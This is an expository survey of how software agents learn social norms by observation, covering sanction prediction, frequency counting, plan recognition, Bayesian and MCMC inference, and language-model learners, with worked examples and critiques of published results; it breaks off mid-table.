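Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, replaced the search for patterns with a neural network that predicts whether the group will punish a given behaviour. Their agents play games in which any agent can zap another within range. Each opportunity to zap becomes a training example, labelled as disapproval if the agent zaps and approval if it chooses not to.

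For each example, let *c* be what the potential punisher saw, and let *z* be 1 if it punished and 0 if it did not. The network outputs Ψ(*c*), its estimate of the probability of punishment. Training over *M* examples reduces the following error:

*L* = −(1/*M*) Σ [*z* log Ψ(*c*) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))]

The first term penalises the network for giving a low probability to punishments that occurred, and the second for giving a high probability to punishments that did not. The network therefore estimates how likely a behaviour is to be punished, which the mining method does not do. In the park, each visitor who ate in front of a punisher without being punished would count as evidence that eating is acceptable.

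The agents also receive a small internal reward for punishing behaviour that the network predicts the group will punish, and a penalty for punishing anything else. As a result, they reinforce whatever pattern of punishment arises first. In one game where berries grow faster if everyone plants the same colour, groups with this design coordinated better and earned more than groups without it. Some of the groups with this design settled on blue berries, although every agent preferred either red or green.

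This is a study of norm emergence, because there was no established norm for the network to discover. The network soon predicted punishments accurately, but the agents were adjusting their punishments to match its predictions, which made the punishments easier to predict. Its accuracy is therefore little evidence of how well a newcomer would do in a settled group.

Two other results are more relevant to an onlooker. In a game about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned from every sanction in the group achieved a higher collective return than agents that learned only from sanctions they observed directly, and both did better than agents without the network. The researchers suggest that local observation gave agents too few examples, which fits the effect of visibility in the restaurant.

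Vinitsky and colleagues also found that if they kept training the network, the group's return rose sharply and then fell, so they stopped training it after a fixed number of steps. They could not establish the cause of the fall. The network may have forgotten the norm because agents stopped offending and it no longer received examples of punished behaviour, or random punishment of cooperative agents may have misled it. Stopping the training preserves what the network has learned but prevents it from learning a new norm if the group changes.

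These games also make it easier to identify the offence. Agents change colour depending on what they last planted or cleaned, so a punisher can judge them without having watched them act. The researchers compare this to finding a child with chocolate on its face after a cookie has disappeared. When an offence leaves no visible trace, the onlooker has to remember what happened.

### Language models as onlookers

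An agent driven by a language model could in principle infer a norm from a few public sanctions, without a special mining algorithm. The NormGym benchmark by Li and colleagues tests this under favourable conditions. A red X marks every offender as soon as it breaks the hidden norm, and at least one of the other agents breaks it during each learning period. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn, updates its stated belief about the norm after each step, and has a permanent record of the violations it has observed.

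The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. The stronger models learned quickly during the first 50 steps and then largely stopped improving, even though they kept breaking norms and receiving sanctions. Human participants, by contrast, mostly reported relying on watching others, or on both watching others and their own mistakes.

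Models may respond differently to their own violations than to those of others partly because the evidence differs. A model that is sanctioned for acting on a false belief gets direct proof that the belief is wrong or incomplete, whereas another agent's punishment may be compatible with what the model already believes. But this does not explain every failure. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within a certain distance of members of another social group. It kept this belief after seeing other agents make 173 such moves without punishment, and changed it only after receiving a sanction itself.

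Li and colleagues also tried to improve a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, through training. The most successful method trained it both to choose permissible actions and to judge whether another agent's proposed action would break the norm. On norms it had not seen in training, its joint success rate rose from zero to 13.7%, but seeing what happened to other agents still had almost no effect on its beliefs. A larger model might respond differently to the same training.

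## How can an agent learn a norm that is hardly ever broken?

In a lift where nobody smokes, nobody gets told off for smoking, so a new agent cannot learn of a ban by watching for punishments. It never sees anyone smoke, sing or sit on the floor. The building may well forbid smoking, while singing in a lift is just unusual and sitting down is pointless on a half-minute ride, but the agent cannot tell these cases apart from what it has observed.

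Alcaraz and colleagues say that methods that look for prohibitions without enforcement mainly assume that the less often agents do something, the more likely it is that the group forbids it. They consider this workable in a small environment but not in a large one, which has too many actions that nobody performs.

Some arithmetic shows when the assumption is reasonable. Suppose that, without any norm, passengers would do something on a share *q* of rides. The chance that it never happens in *n* independent rides is (1 − *q*)^*n*. If passengers would otherwise smoke on one ride in ten, the chance of 100 smoke-free rides is 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. If they would sing on one ride in a thousand, the chance of 100 rides without singing is about 0.90. After 100 rides without either, the newcomer therefore has good reason to suspect a norm against smoking but little reason to suspect one against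 singing. However, the newcomer doesn't know *q*, because it has never seen what passengers would do without the norm.

### Copying the majority

The simplest solution is to do whatever most other agents do, without trying to work out the norm. In *Learning to Be Thoughtless*, Epstein (2001) built a model in which agents do this and also learn how much to think about it. Each agent looks at the neighbours within a certain distance and copies the majority. It increases that distance if looking slightly further would give a different result, and reduces it if looking less far would give the same result. Where everyone nearby behaves alike, agents end up checking very few neighbours, which illustrates Epstein's main point that individuals often think less about a norm the stronger it is. The model produces neighbourhoods that are uniform inside but differ from one another, and long stable periods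 that end abruptly.

Copying works well for a prohibition that everyone respects. An imitator will not smoke in the lift, because nobody else does. It is also needlessly cautious, since it will not sing there either, even though singing is allowed. Its behaviour therefore has high precision, because what it does is usually permitted, but low recall, because it avoids many other permitted actions. Copying works badly when most agents break the norm, as when an imitator speeds on a road because most other drivers do.

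Agents in imitation models expect nothing of one another, which is partly why Savarimuthu held that imitation captures conventions but not norms. Imitation does not even meet the economist Peyton Young's definition of a convention, quoted by Mahmoud and colleagues, which also requires agents to expect others to conform and to want to conform given that others do. Models of social norms draw on two unrelated notions, regularities and obligations, as Cecconi, Andrighetto and Conte (2013) point out, and imitation transmits only regularities.

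### Counting what most agents do

A learner that counts behaviour instead of copying it can at least state what it has found. Mahmoud, Mustapha and colleagues (2013) proposed such a learner, the Potential Norms Mining Algorithm, in *Potential Norms Detection in Social Agent Societies*. Most earlier methods needed a third party to punish violations, and they wanted an agent to be able to revise its norms without one.

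The algorithm is one part of a larger procedure, which *Building norms-adaptable agents from Potential Norms Detection Technique (PNDT)* sets out:

1. The agent keeps its current norms in a belief base.
2. It observes the community.
3. The mining algorithm formats the data, filters them and extracts potential norms.
4. The agent verifies the norms it has detected.
5. It updates its belief base.

The agent repeats the procedure when its local environment changes, or when it starts to think more or less about its behaviour. The second trigger resembles Epstein's model, which the team cites.

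*A norms mining approach to norms detection in multi-agent systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2012) describes a visitor agent that gets its data from the system's log file, interactions with local agents, and observation of them, depending on which are available. A companion paper, *The Semantics of Norms Mining in Multi-agent Systems* (2012), adds that the visitor identifies the components that contribute to a norm's strength.

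The learner needs a threshold to turn counts into norms. In their 2014 review, Mahmoud and colleagues call a norm "potential" if most of the population has adopted it and "weak" if only a minority has, which implies a threshold of half the population. For example, if 18 of 20 passengers face the door, facing the door is a potential norm.

Mahmoud, Ahmad and Mohd Yusoff (2016), in *Development and implementation of a technique for norms-adaptable agents*, tested the technique in a simulated lift. They conclude that it performs satisfactorily, although its success rate depends on how they set the environment's variables. This is limited evidence, because a lift is a small setting with few things to do, where counting should work best.

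The main advantage of counting is that the agent can easily justify its conclusions, for example by reporting that nine passengers in ten do something. But common behaviour need not be obligatory. Passengers press a button because the lift will not move otherwise. They may also press one for somebody who cannot reach it. Mahmoud and colleagues use this kind of help to define a "recommendation norm", which brings thanks when followed but no penalty when ignored. If most passengers help, an agent cannot distinguish the recommendation from an obligation by counting alone.

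Prohibitions are even harder to learn. An agent can count how often an action occurs, but not how often it would occur without a norm. It therefore cannot tell whether an action is rare because it is prohibited (perhaps smoking) or because few agents want to do it (perhaps singing).

### Comparing the chosen plan with the alternatives

In Oren and Meneguzzi's *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, the learner suspects a prohibition only if an agent avoids an option that would have served its goals. Singing in a lift serves nobody's goals, so the learner does not suspect a prohibition when nobody sings there.

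The learner needs to know which plans are available. The researchers assume that all agents share a plan library, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones. Flying somewhere, for example, involves buying a ticket, going to the airport and taking the flight, and a traveller can get to the airport by bicycle, car or public transport. The learner uses the library in reverse, parsing a series of small actions to infer which larger task they belong to.

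A newcomer may not have such a library. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) suggests that a newcomer could sometimes infer the possible plans from public information, such as transport timetables. Otherwise, it may have to assume that other agents are like itself.

Each norm in this method has a context, which is a task, and a condition, which is a smaller task or a state. For example, **F**<sub>travel</sub> at(London) forbids being in London while travelling, but not at other times. The basic algorithm starts with a list of every possible obligation and an empty list of possible prohibitions. It then takes each observed journey in turn:

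1. Work out the traveller's plan and goal.
2. List everything the traveller did and every state it passed through. These might be obligatory. They cannot be forbidden, because the algorithm assumes that nobody breaks a norm.
3. Generate every other plan with the same starting point and goal.
4. Add anything that appears in those plans but not in the observed one to the possible prohibitions.
5. Remove from the possible prohibitions anything that any traveller has done. Remove from the possible obligations anything this traveller did not do, but only for tasks that the journey included.

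Suppose travellers can get from Aberdeen to Paris through London, Amsterdam or Dublin, and must buy a ticket on every route. Two journeys change the lists as follows:

| | Possible obligations | Possible prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Before any journey | Everything | None |
| After a journey through Amsterdam | Buy a ticket; pass through Amsterdam | London; Dublin |
| After a journey through Dublin | Buy a ticket | London |

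The algorithm already treats a ban on London as a possible norm, but two journeys are very weak evidence. If both travellers had chosen at random among the three routes, the chance of neither going through London would have been (2/3)², or 44%. The lists do not record how much evidence supports each entry.

### Allowing for a few violations

In the basic version, the algorithm permanently rules out a norm after a single violation. For example, if one traveller goes through London despite a ban, the algorithm rules out the ban, and if one traveller neglects an obligation, the algorithm deletes that obligation from the list.

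Oren and Meneguzzi therefore propose a version that counts the evidence for and against each possible norm and accepts the norm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. If 18 travellers avoid London and two go through it, the ratio for a ban is 18/2 = 9. With a threshold of 5, the learner would accept the ban despite the two violations.

The published pseudocode would not produce this result, because it never increases the count against an obligation. Once one traveller goes through London, the pseudocode treats doing so as a possible obligation. A final step then deletes any obligation and prohibition that contradict each other, so the ban on London is deleted too. To fix this, a programmer would have to count each journey that reached its goal without going through London as evidence against an obligation to go there.

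Choosing the threshold is also difficult, because the ratio depends on the number of alternatives. If travellers spread evenly over three routes with no norm, they avoid each route twice as often as they use it, so the ratio is 2. With ten routes it is 9, the same as for the broken ban on London, and an agent with a fixed threshold of 5 would infer that all ten are forbidden. Cranefield and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 when they compared this version with other methods. They found that it inferred too many norms and so rejected acceptable plans. The low threshold may be partly why.

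The counting version also accepts any prohibition that has no evidence against it, even if there is no evidence for it. Anything no traveller has done therefore counts as forbidden, whether or not it would have been useful. Singing in the lift would again count as forbidden, so this version loses the main advantage of comparing plans.

Cranefield and colleagues think this version needs too much memory for any domain of reasonable size. The learner keeps four counts for every combination of task and condition, two for a possible obligation and two for a possible prohibition. A condition can be a complete description of the world. With 20 yes-or-no facts, there are about a million such descriptions, and each further fact doubles the number. Oren and Meneguzzi suggest compressing the lists, for example by storing only the norms that the learner has ruled out.

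### The unpublished test and the false alarms

Oren and Meneguzzi describe only one test of their method, an unpublished simulation of drivers on a network of multi-lane roads. Norms required or banned certain places and types of behaviour, such as turning left. When every driver complied, a newcomer that watched them identified the required and forbidden places and behaviours. The researchers give no figures. The test also used a simpler form of norm that applied to whole journeys, so it did not show whether the method can learn a norm's context.

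They also describe several ways in which the method can infer norms that do not exist:

- **Too few journeys.** The test produced many false obligations when the learner had seen only a few journeys, because the travellers happened to have done the same things.
- **No alternative.** Every traveller to Paris buys a ticket because no plan works without one. More observations will not remove this false obligation.
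- **Blocked routes.** A place that bans have cut off also looks forbidden, although this error is harmless for an agent that obeys the bans.
- **Interference.** A driver may avoid a road because other drivers are blocking it. The method assumes that agents do not get in one another's way.
- **Cost.** Agents may avoid a plan because it is expensive.

The method can also miss norms. It cannot represent an obligation that arises only after a violation, such as a duty to compensate the victim. If a rational agent gains more than it loses by breaking a norm, it may break the norm regularly, so the learner sees little avoidance.

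### Twenty travellers who avoid London

The problem of cost is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose 20 travellers fly from Aberdeen to Paris and none goes through London. If the three routes are equally good and each traveller chooses independently, the chance of this happening without a norm is:

(2/3)^20 ≈ 0.0003

The chance of a permitted place going unused is about one in 3,300, so coincidence is a poor explanation. It is a better explanation when the learner checks many places at once. Among 1,000 permitted places with that same chance, the learner should expect about 0.3 false prohibitions.

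The calculation also assumes that the 20 choices are independent, but Oren and Meneguzzi allow all the observed journeys to come from a single agent. If four commuters made the 20 journeys and each always takes the same route, only four choices are independent, and the chance that none of the commuters prefers London is (2/3)^4, or about 20%.

Now suppose the London ticket costs more. If all the travellers buy the cheapest ticket, the chance that none goes through London is 1, with or without a norm, so the 20 journeys provide no evidence of a ban. If the higher price instead reduces London's share of journeys from a third to a twentieth, the chance of seeing none in 20 without a ban is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so that result would be unsurprising.

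The algorithm would treat all these cases alike, because it compares plans without considering their costs. This is a little surprising, since the researchers assume that every agent knows the natural rewards in the environment, such as which roads are full of potholes. They leave costs to future work. Cranefield and colleagues similarly suggest giving more weight to lower-cost plans, which they expect would help a learner identify norms faster and more accurately.

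If price alone can explain why travellers avoid London, the agent needs to observe journeys at different prices, because more journeys at the same prices would fit the same explanation. If the route through London becomes the cheapest and travellers still avoid it, they are paying extra to do so, and price cannot explain their choice.

### A group norm or a personal habit?

Travellers who pay more to avoid London may be following habits or private principles rather than doing what the group expects. Alcaraz and colleagues find that frequency can separate personal norms from group norms when the population is large and the group norms dominate. Frequency becomes unreliable when the population keeps changing, when individuals have strong strategies of their own, or when there are subgroups. They regard the problem as open when there is only one agent to watch.

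The competing explanations predict different things outside the original 20 journeys:

| Why nobody went through London | What the learner might see later |
|---|---|
| The ticket cost more | Travellers use London once the fares are equal |
| Each traveller had a habit or private principle | Other travellers use London and nobody objects |
| One subgroup had a rule | Members object when another member uses London, but not when an outsider does |
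| The whole group had a norm | Travellers object when anyone in the group uses London |

A traveller who pays extra to avoid London is not doing so to save money, but may be following either a private principle or a group norm. To tell which, the learner needs to know how travellers judge one another. Seeing how others react to a single violation could therefore teach it more than many further compliant journeys. It would learn less if nobody reacted, since the others may not have noticed the violation or may disapprove without showing it.

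The policy institute Chatham House describes surveys that ask people what they expect of one another and how they judge a practice, to find out whether a social norm or something else sustains it. A software agent could similarly ask the travellers whether they think others would disapprove of a trip through London, and whether they would disapprove themselves. If a traveller mentions only the fare, the agent has a reason to doubt the norm.

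### Norms that hold only for a subgroup

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes that newcomers to a community have to learn both what the norms are and whom each norm applies to. A learner that pools everyone's behaviour can easily misjudge whom a norm applies to.

Suppose ten of the 20 travellers work for a company that forbids its staff to go through London, while the other ten choose freely and three of them use London. Oren and Meneguzzi's basic algorithm would discard the ban after the first of those three journeys. A corrected counting version would count 17 journeys that avoided London and three that did not, a ratio of 5.7. With a threshold of 5 it would wrongly extend the ban to everyone, and with a threshold of 6 it would fail to detect the company's ban at all.

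If the learner knows who works for the company, it can analyse the two groups separately. The chance that ten travellers would all avoid London without a norm is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%. But a learner that doesn't know which groups matter may try dividing travellers by employer, age, luggage and so on. Among 60 such groups of ten, about one should avoid London by chance.

Few researchers have tried to detect subgroups, and Alcaraz and colleagues found this the least explored question in their literature review. They report that *Norms detection and assimilation in multi-agent systems* (2012) analyses clusters of similar behaviour to identify divisions in a society. Other researchers compared open-source software projects to find conventions specific to each community. Such comparisons need similar records from each project, and missing data can distort the results.

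A cluster of agents that behave alike may not share a norm. In a restaurant, waiters and customers would form two clear clusters because they have different roles. Epstein's model shows that clusters can form even among agents with identical roles, since imitation alone produces neighbourhoods with different customs. Clusters that are too large hide the rules of smaller groups, while clusters that are too small make one agent's habits look like the norms of a group.

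Once a newcomer has found the subgroups, it must still decide which one to join. A traveller who does not work for the company has no reason to adopt its ban on London, even after identifying the ban accurately. Alcaraz and colleagues describe a theoretical framework in which an agent weighs its ability to adapt against what fitting in with each group would require, and concludes that it can, could or cannot assimilate.

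## How can an agent weigh compliance, violation and punishment together?

Suppose 18 travellers avoid London, two go through it, and a bystander shouts at one of the two. A method that infers norms from sanctions uses only the shout, and one that compares plans uses only the routes. In 2016, Cranefield and colleagues, who included designers of both methods, combined the two kinds of evidence using Bayesian inference, which revises the probability of a hypothesis as new evidence arrives.

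### Comparing each norm with no norm at all

The learner starts with a list of every norm it can express. In the team's experiments, agents travel through a network of places, and a norm may require or forbid visiting a place. A norm may also apply only after an agent reaches a certain place, and then require or forbid visiting a particular place, either as the next stop or at any later point.

For each candidate norm *H*, the learner keeps the odds of *H* against *H*₀, the hypothesis that there are no norms. After each observation *D*, it updates them:

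*O*(*H* | *D*) = *O*(*H*) × *p*(*D* | *H*) / *p*(*D* | *H*₀)

Here *O*(*H*) is the odds before the observation and *O*(*H* | *D*) is the odds after it. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the norm held divided by its probability if there were no norms. Every candidate starts with odds of 0.5, so it is initially half as probable as the absence of norms.

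To calculate a probability for each norm rather than odds, the learner would need a complete list of mutually exclusive hypotheses, but norms are not mutually exclusive. Where only two roads leave a junction, for example, a ban on the left-hand road has the same effect as a duty to take the right-hand one, and a group could hold both norms. The odds formula avoids this problem because it needs only the candidate norm and *H*₀. However, the learner has to assess each candidate as if it were the only norm, so it can attribute behaviour to one norm when another produced it.

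### What a sanction adds

Three probabilities determine how much the learner makes of a sanction:

- *p*<sub>obs</sub>: the probability that somebody notices a violation
- *p*<sub>sanc</sub>: the probability that a noticed violation brings a sanction
- *p*<sub>pun</sub>: the probability of a stray punishment after any step, for instance out of malice or because of the punisher's private values

The likelihood of what the learner sees at each step is then:

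| | Sanction | No sanction |
|---|---|---|
| The step breaks the candidate norm | *p*<sub>pun</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>pun</sub>) *p*<sub>obs</sub> *p*<sub>sanc</sub> | (1 − *p*<sub>pun</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>obs</sub> *p*<sub>sanc</sub>) |
| The step does not break it | *p*<sub>pun</sub> | 1 − *p*<sub>pun</sub> |

The team set *p*<sub>obs</sub> and *p*<sub>sanc</sub> to 0.99 and *p*<sub>pun</sub> to 0.01. A sanction after a violation then has a probability of about 0.98 if the norm exists and 0.01 if there are no norms, so seeing one multiplies the norm's odds by about 98. The probabilities of seeing no sanction are about 0.02 and 0.99, so its absence multiplies the odds by about 0.02. A step that complies with the candidate norm leaves its odds unchanged even if somebody punishes it, because the punishment is equally likely under both hypotheses.

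In this formula, each visitor who eats without being sanctioned counts heavily against a ban on eating. Mining only the events before a sanction misses this evidence, so it made eating in the park look as suspicious as littering. But the formula assumes that a sanction immediately follows the violation. If a punisher reacts one step late, the learner counts the littering as unpunished and attributes the sanction to whatever the visitor did next.

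The learner also needs a realistic estimate of how often violations bring sanctions. In one of the park simulations, punishers reacted to 25% of littering. With the 2016 parameters, one punished and three unpunished cases of littering would together divide the odds of a littering ban by about 1,300, and the learner would conclude that littering was acceptable. If it assumed a sanction rate of 25%, the same four cases would multiply the odds by about 11.

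### What the choice of route adds

For the second source of evidence, the learner needs to know the traveller's goal *g*, meaning its start and destination, and the plans that would achieve it. Cranefield and colleagues assume that a traveller first decides whether to respect the norm. If so, it picks at random among the plans that comply. Otherwise it picks among all of them. The likelihood of an observed path *o* under a candidate norm *n* is:

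*p*(*o* | *n*, *g*) = *c* × *W*(*o*, *n*) / *W*(*n*) + (1 − *c*) × *W*(*o*) / *W*

- *c* is the assumed compliance rate, the share of runs in which the traveller respects the norm.
- *W* is the total weight of all plans for the goal, and *W*(*o*) the weight of those that contain the observed path.
- *W*(*n*) is the weight of the plans that comply with the norm, and *W*(*o*, *n*) the weight of those that both comply and contain the path.

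A plan's weight can reflect its cost or popularity, though the team weighted all plans equally. Without a norm, every plan complies and the formula reduces to *W*(*o*) / *W*.

For example, a traveller has four equally good routes to Paris, two of them through London, and is assumed to comply with norms 99% of the time. If London is forbidden, the traveller takes a given route that avoids it with probability 0.99 × 1/2 + 0.01 × 1/4 = 0.4975. Without the ban, that probability is 0.25, so observing such a route about doubles the odds that London is forbidden. A given route through London has probability 0.01 × 1/4 = 0.0025 under the ban and 0.25 without it, so observing one divides the odds by 100.

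The weights can account for price, which caused errors in the method of comparing plans. If the London routes are expensive and would attract only a twentieth of travellers anyway, a run that avoids London multiplies the odds by 1.05. Twenty such runs multiply them by 2.8, compared with about 950,000 when all four routes are equally attractive.

### When a punished violation counts for almost nothing

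Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives the full effect of a run. With four equal routes, the results depend heavily on the assumed compliance rate:

| What the learner sees | Odds at 99% compliance | Odds at 70% compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant run | × 1.99 | × 1.7 |
| Violating run, leaving sanctions aside | × 0.01 | × 0.3 |
| Punished violation | × 0.98 | × 29 |
| Unpunished violation | × 0.0002 | × 0.006 |

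If an agent assumes 99% compliance, seeing a violation punished barely changes its odds that the norm exists. The sanction is about a hundred times more likely if the norm exists, but the violation is a hundred times less likely. If the agent assumes 70% compliance, the violation counts much less against the norm, so the sanction outweighs it and the odds rise 29-fold. A newcomer that wrongly assumes near-perfect compliance will therefore learn almost nothing from punished violations, the only evidence that a sanction-mining learner uses.

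### The test against the two earlier methods

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a random network of 35 places with seven real norms. They scored the learner by behavioural precision and recall. When 1% of runs ignored the norms, both rose quickly over the first ten observations, then slowly.

They then compared the three methods with sanctions visible, averaging over 50 repetitions. After 20 observations, precision and recall were:

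| Runs that ignore the norms | Bayesian | Data mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% / 96% | 45% / 5% | 0% / 0% |
| 30% | 67% / 85% | 5% / 1% | 0% / 0% |
| 60% | 62% / 81% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 100% | 57% / 74% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The paper's label "100% violations" is a little misleading, because agents in that condition choose among all the routes without regard to the norms, and some comply by chance. Their choices carry no information about the norms, so sanctions are the only evidence of them. The data-mining method needs violations to learn from, yet it also scored zero in that condition.

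Even so, the Bayesian learner was far from safe. Its precision of 65% means that about one plan in three would break a norm. It almost always adopted its 18 highest-ranked candidates, although there were only seven real norms. If those 18 had included all seven, its precision would have been perfect, so it must often have missed at least one that mattered.

The gap between the methods probably also overstates the Bayesian advantage. The team acknowledge that they wrote the real norms in the language of their own method, so the other methods may not have been able to express them. They consider the comparison valid because they scored behaviour and not the wording of norms, but this only partly solves the problem. A method that cannot express "do not visit London after Dublin" may infer a ban on London altogether, which will lower its behavioural recall. The simulated travellers also chose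 their routes by the procedure that the Bayesian formula assumes.

Two further details are reasons for caution. The spread of the data-mining scores at 1% violations shows that precision was either 0% or 100% in each run, so an average of 45% is impossible with 50 runs but possible with 20. Cranefield and Ashish Dhiman also later mentioned that the network was a tree. Unless travellers can double back, a tree has only one route between any two places, so a compliant journey could not have raised a norm's odds. The learner would have had to rely on sanctions and ruling out norms that travellers broke.

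### Do people weigh the evidence this way?

In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) asked 200 people in the United States about two short stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table, and Casey, who has been watching, may ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops crumpled paper in the street and Darcy may object. Some participants estimated how likely the norm, the characters' desires and their actions were. Tan and Ong fed these estimates into Bayesian models and compared the models' output with other participants' judgments of the norm and the desires, made after learning what the characters did.

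Participants believed in the norm less after a violation, and more again if the onlooker objected. The models differed in how they connected norms with desires. The model that did best on average let a norm influence both what people want and what they do, and its predictions correlated at 0.94 with participants' judgements. The correlation was 0.93 for a model in which norms affected only actions, and 0.91 for one in which they worked only through desires.

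The results behind these averages differ between the two stories. The model with both influences did best on littering but worst of the three on trays, where a model with desires and no norms matched it at 0.94. A model with norms and no desires did badly on both stories, at 0.38 and 0.46. The study therefore supports the idea that people consider desires alongside norms, but it doesn't support any one account of how the two interact. Many participants were also sure of the norm before anybody acted, and they judged single events, so the results don't show how quickly people learn an unfamiliar norm.

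The onlooker's desires matter for software too, because Casey may object out of a private dislike of abandoned trays. The 2016 method treats such motives as random noise, at a rate of 1% per step. Like sanction mining, it can therefore mistake one consistent punisher's private rule for a group norm. Cranefield and colleagues suggest adding a measure of trust, so that the learner discounts objections from an agent that often sanctions trustworthy members.

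### Searching a language that has no complete list of norms

The 2016 method needs a finite list of candidates. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) removes this requirement by having the learner generate candidates from a grammar. The grammar allows an obligation to depend on an arbitrarily long sequence of earlier moves, so no finite list could contain every candidate. A candidate is either a single norm or a pair in which a permission makes an exception to an obligation or prohibition. The learner evaluates the pair as a whole, which the 2016 method cannot do.

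The search uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that explore a large space by a random walk and spend more time on more probable candidates. From its current candidate *θ*, the learner picks a random part of the expression and rewrites it to get a new candidate *θ*\*. It then calculates:

*r* = [*p*(obs | *θ*\*) *p*(*θ*\*) *J*(*θ* | *θ*\*)] / [*p*(obs | *θ*) *p*(*θ*) *J*(*θ*\* | *θ*)]

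Here *p*(obs | *θ*) is the likelihood of everything observed so far, *p*(*θ*) is the candidate's prior probability, and *J*(*θ*\* | *θ*) is the chance of proposing *θ*\* from *θ*. The learner moves to the new candidate with probability *r*, or always if *r* exceeds 1. The grammar gives "no norm" a prior of one half and favours short, general norms over long, specific ones. Cranefield and Dhiman also reduced the prior of any candidate that explained the observations no better than "no norm".

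They tested the search on a simulated robot arm that moves coloured blocks between three zones. The true norm required the robot to put a block in zone 2 if it had just put a red block in zone 1, but permitted square blocks in zone 3. The share of runs that ignored the norm ranged from 0% to 55%, with three trials at each level. The learner knew this share, or had estimated it accurately.

With noise of up to 25%, the candidate with the highest probability was the true norm or an equivalent. At higher levels, "no norm" sometimes explained the behaviour better. A learner that followed the candidate it had visited most often had a precision of 77% to 98% and a recall of 88% to 98%. These scores are less impressive than they look because the obligation applied only after a particular move, and an agent that ignored it would often have complied anyway.

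On the 2016 travel problem, which had 1,932 candidate norms, the search achieved 68% precision and 90% recall at 1% violations, about as good as the original method. At 30% violations, it was somewhat worse than the original method on both measures. The original method is therefore the better choice when a complete list is available.

The search found good norms, but the time it spent on each candidate was not a reliable measure of that candidate's probability. The researchers ran ten random walks per trial and checked whether the walks were settling on the same distribution of candidates. The test statistic should fall towards 1 as the walks get longer, but it rose on average from 1.05 to 1.24.

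### Learning norms from agents with their own interests

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) applies Bayesian learning to agents that plan ahead and collect rewards over hundreds of steps. It uses a Markov game, a model in which several agents act at each step, their combined actions change the environment, and each agent earns its own reward. In this game, agents pick apples, which regrow more slowly if the nearby river is dirty. Norms restrict picking and require some agents to clean the river or pay the cleaner, but there are no sanctions for breaking them.

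The learner assumes that everyone else knows the norms and follows them while pursuing their own interests. An agent that walks past apples it could have eaten is therefore evidence of a prohibition. For each candidate norm *ν*, the learner updates its belief *P*<sub>*t*</sub>(*ν*) at step *t*:

*P*<sub>*t*+1</sub>(*ν*) ∝ *π*(*a* | *h*, *s*, *ν*) × *P*<sub>*t*</sub>(*ν*)

The factor *π* is the probability that the other agents would take their latest actions *a*, given the history *h* and current state *s*, if *ν* were the only norm. To estimate it, the learner calculates the future reward each possible action would bring an agent that follows the norm. The probability of an action rises exponentially with this reward. The estimate therefore directly accounts for what agents gain and lose by their actions, but the learner has to plan for the other agents.

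In 13 runs per condition, a learner watched three experienced agents for 300 steps and considered 68 possible norms. When the group held five norms, the learner found 83% of them, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. When the group held one norm, the learner found it in 57% of runs, and only 6% of the norms it accepted were real. These averages imply that the learner accepted roughly nine false norms in both cases.

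Some of the false norms described the environment. Because agents cleaned the river regularly, nobody moved while it was more than 55% dirty, and the learner concluded that moving then was forbidden. Other false norms overlapped with real ones. When one norm fully explains what agents do, similar candidates should lose support, but they don't here because the learner updates each belief separately. The learner also missed farmers' real obligation to pay cleaners. Farmers had to chase cleaners to pay them and often failed, so after 300 steps the learner gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4.

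### Recent attempts to improve the inference

Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, tried to stop this kind of learner from accepting useless norms. They simulated doctors at a vertigo clinic, with two protocols from the clinic's practice and six decoys in each experiment. Every 100 steps, the agents tried out the norms they believed in and adjusted their beliefs according to the results. The team also smoothed the updates so that beliefs would not change suddenly.

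After 5,000 steps, 20 agents gave the two protocols average probabilities of 0.87 and 0.80, the highest of any candidates. But for about 2,000 steps, the agents could not clearly distinguish the second protocol, which required doctors to attend teaching sessions, from the decoys. The agents also earned a reward for following either protocol and received a penalty for breaking it, so they were no longer learning only by observation.

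*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) uses a language model to generate the candidates, which are short programs that might describe an agent's observed behaviour. Bayesian inference then weights the programs by how well they predict what the agent does next. Each program predicts one action, which gets a probability of 1 − *ε*, while the other actions share *ε*, a small allowance for error. The method models individual behaviour rather than norms, but a newcomer could adapt it by having a language model suggest plausible norms and testing them with the odds formula.

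A language model does not reliably weigh compliance, violation and punishment together by itself. In one NormGym episode described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a false belief despite many unpunished moves that contradicted it. The benchmark marks every violation immediately, so a Bayesian learner that knew this would have dropped the belief after the first such move.

Yet language models may do better than Bayesian learners when all the other agents share a habit. Li and colleagues took the eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents a habit unrelated to the norm. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, although its success rate fell on two of them. A Bayesian learner that relied on compliant runs could easily have been misled, because its odds in favour of a norm rise whenever all agents avoid an available option, whatever their reason.

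### When the norms change

Alcaraz lists Bayesian updating among the ways an agent can adapt to drifting norms without relearning them from scratch. How fast the agent adapts depends on the direction of the change and on what the agent assumes.

In the earlier example of the ban on London, with four equal routes and the 2016 parameters, twenty compliant runs multiply the ban's odds by about 950,000. If the group then drops the ban, each unpunished run through London divides the odds by about 5,000. After one such run, the odds are still about 190 times their starting value, but after a second they are below it.

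If the learner assumes 70% compliance, twenty compliant runs multiply the odds by only about 41,000, but each unpunished violation divides them by only about 170. It then takes three. The number rises further if the learner expects fewer sanctions:

| Sanctions the learner expects | Unpunished violations needed at 99% compliance | At 70% compliance |
|---|---|---|
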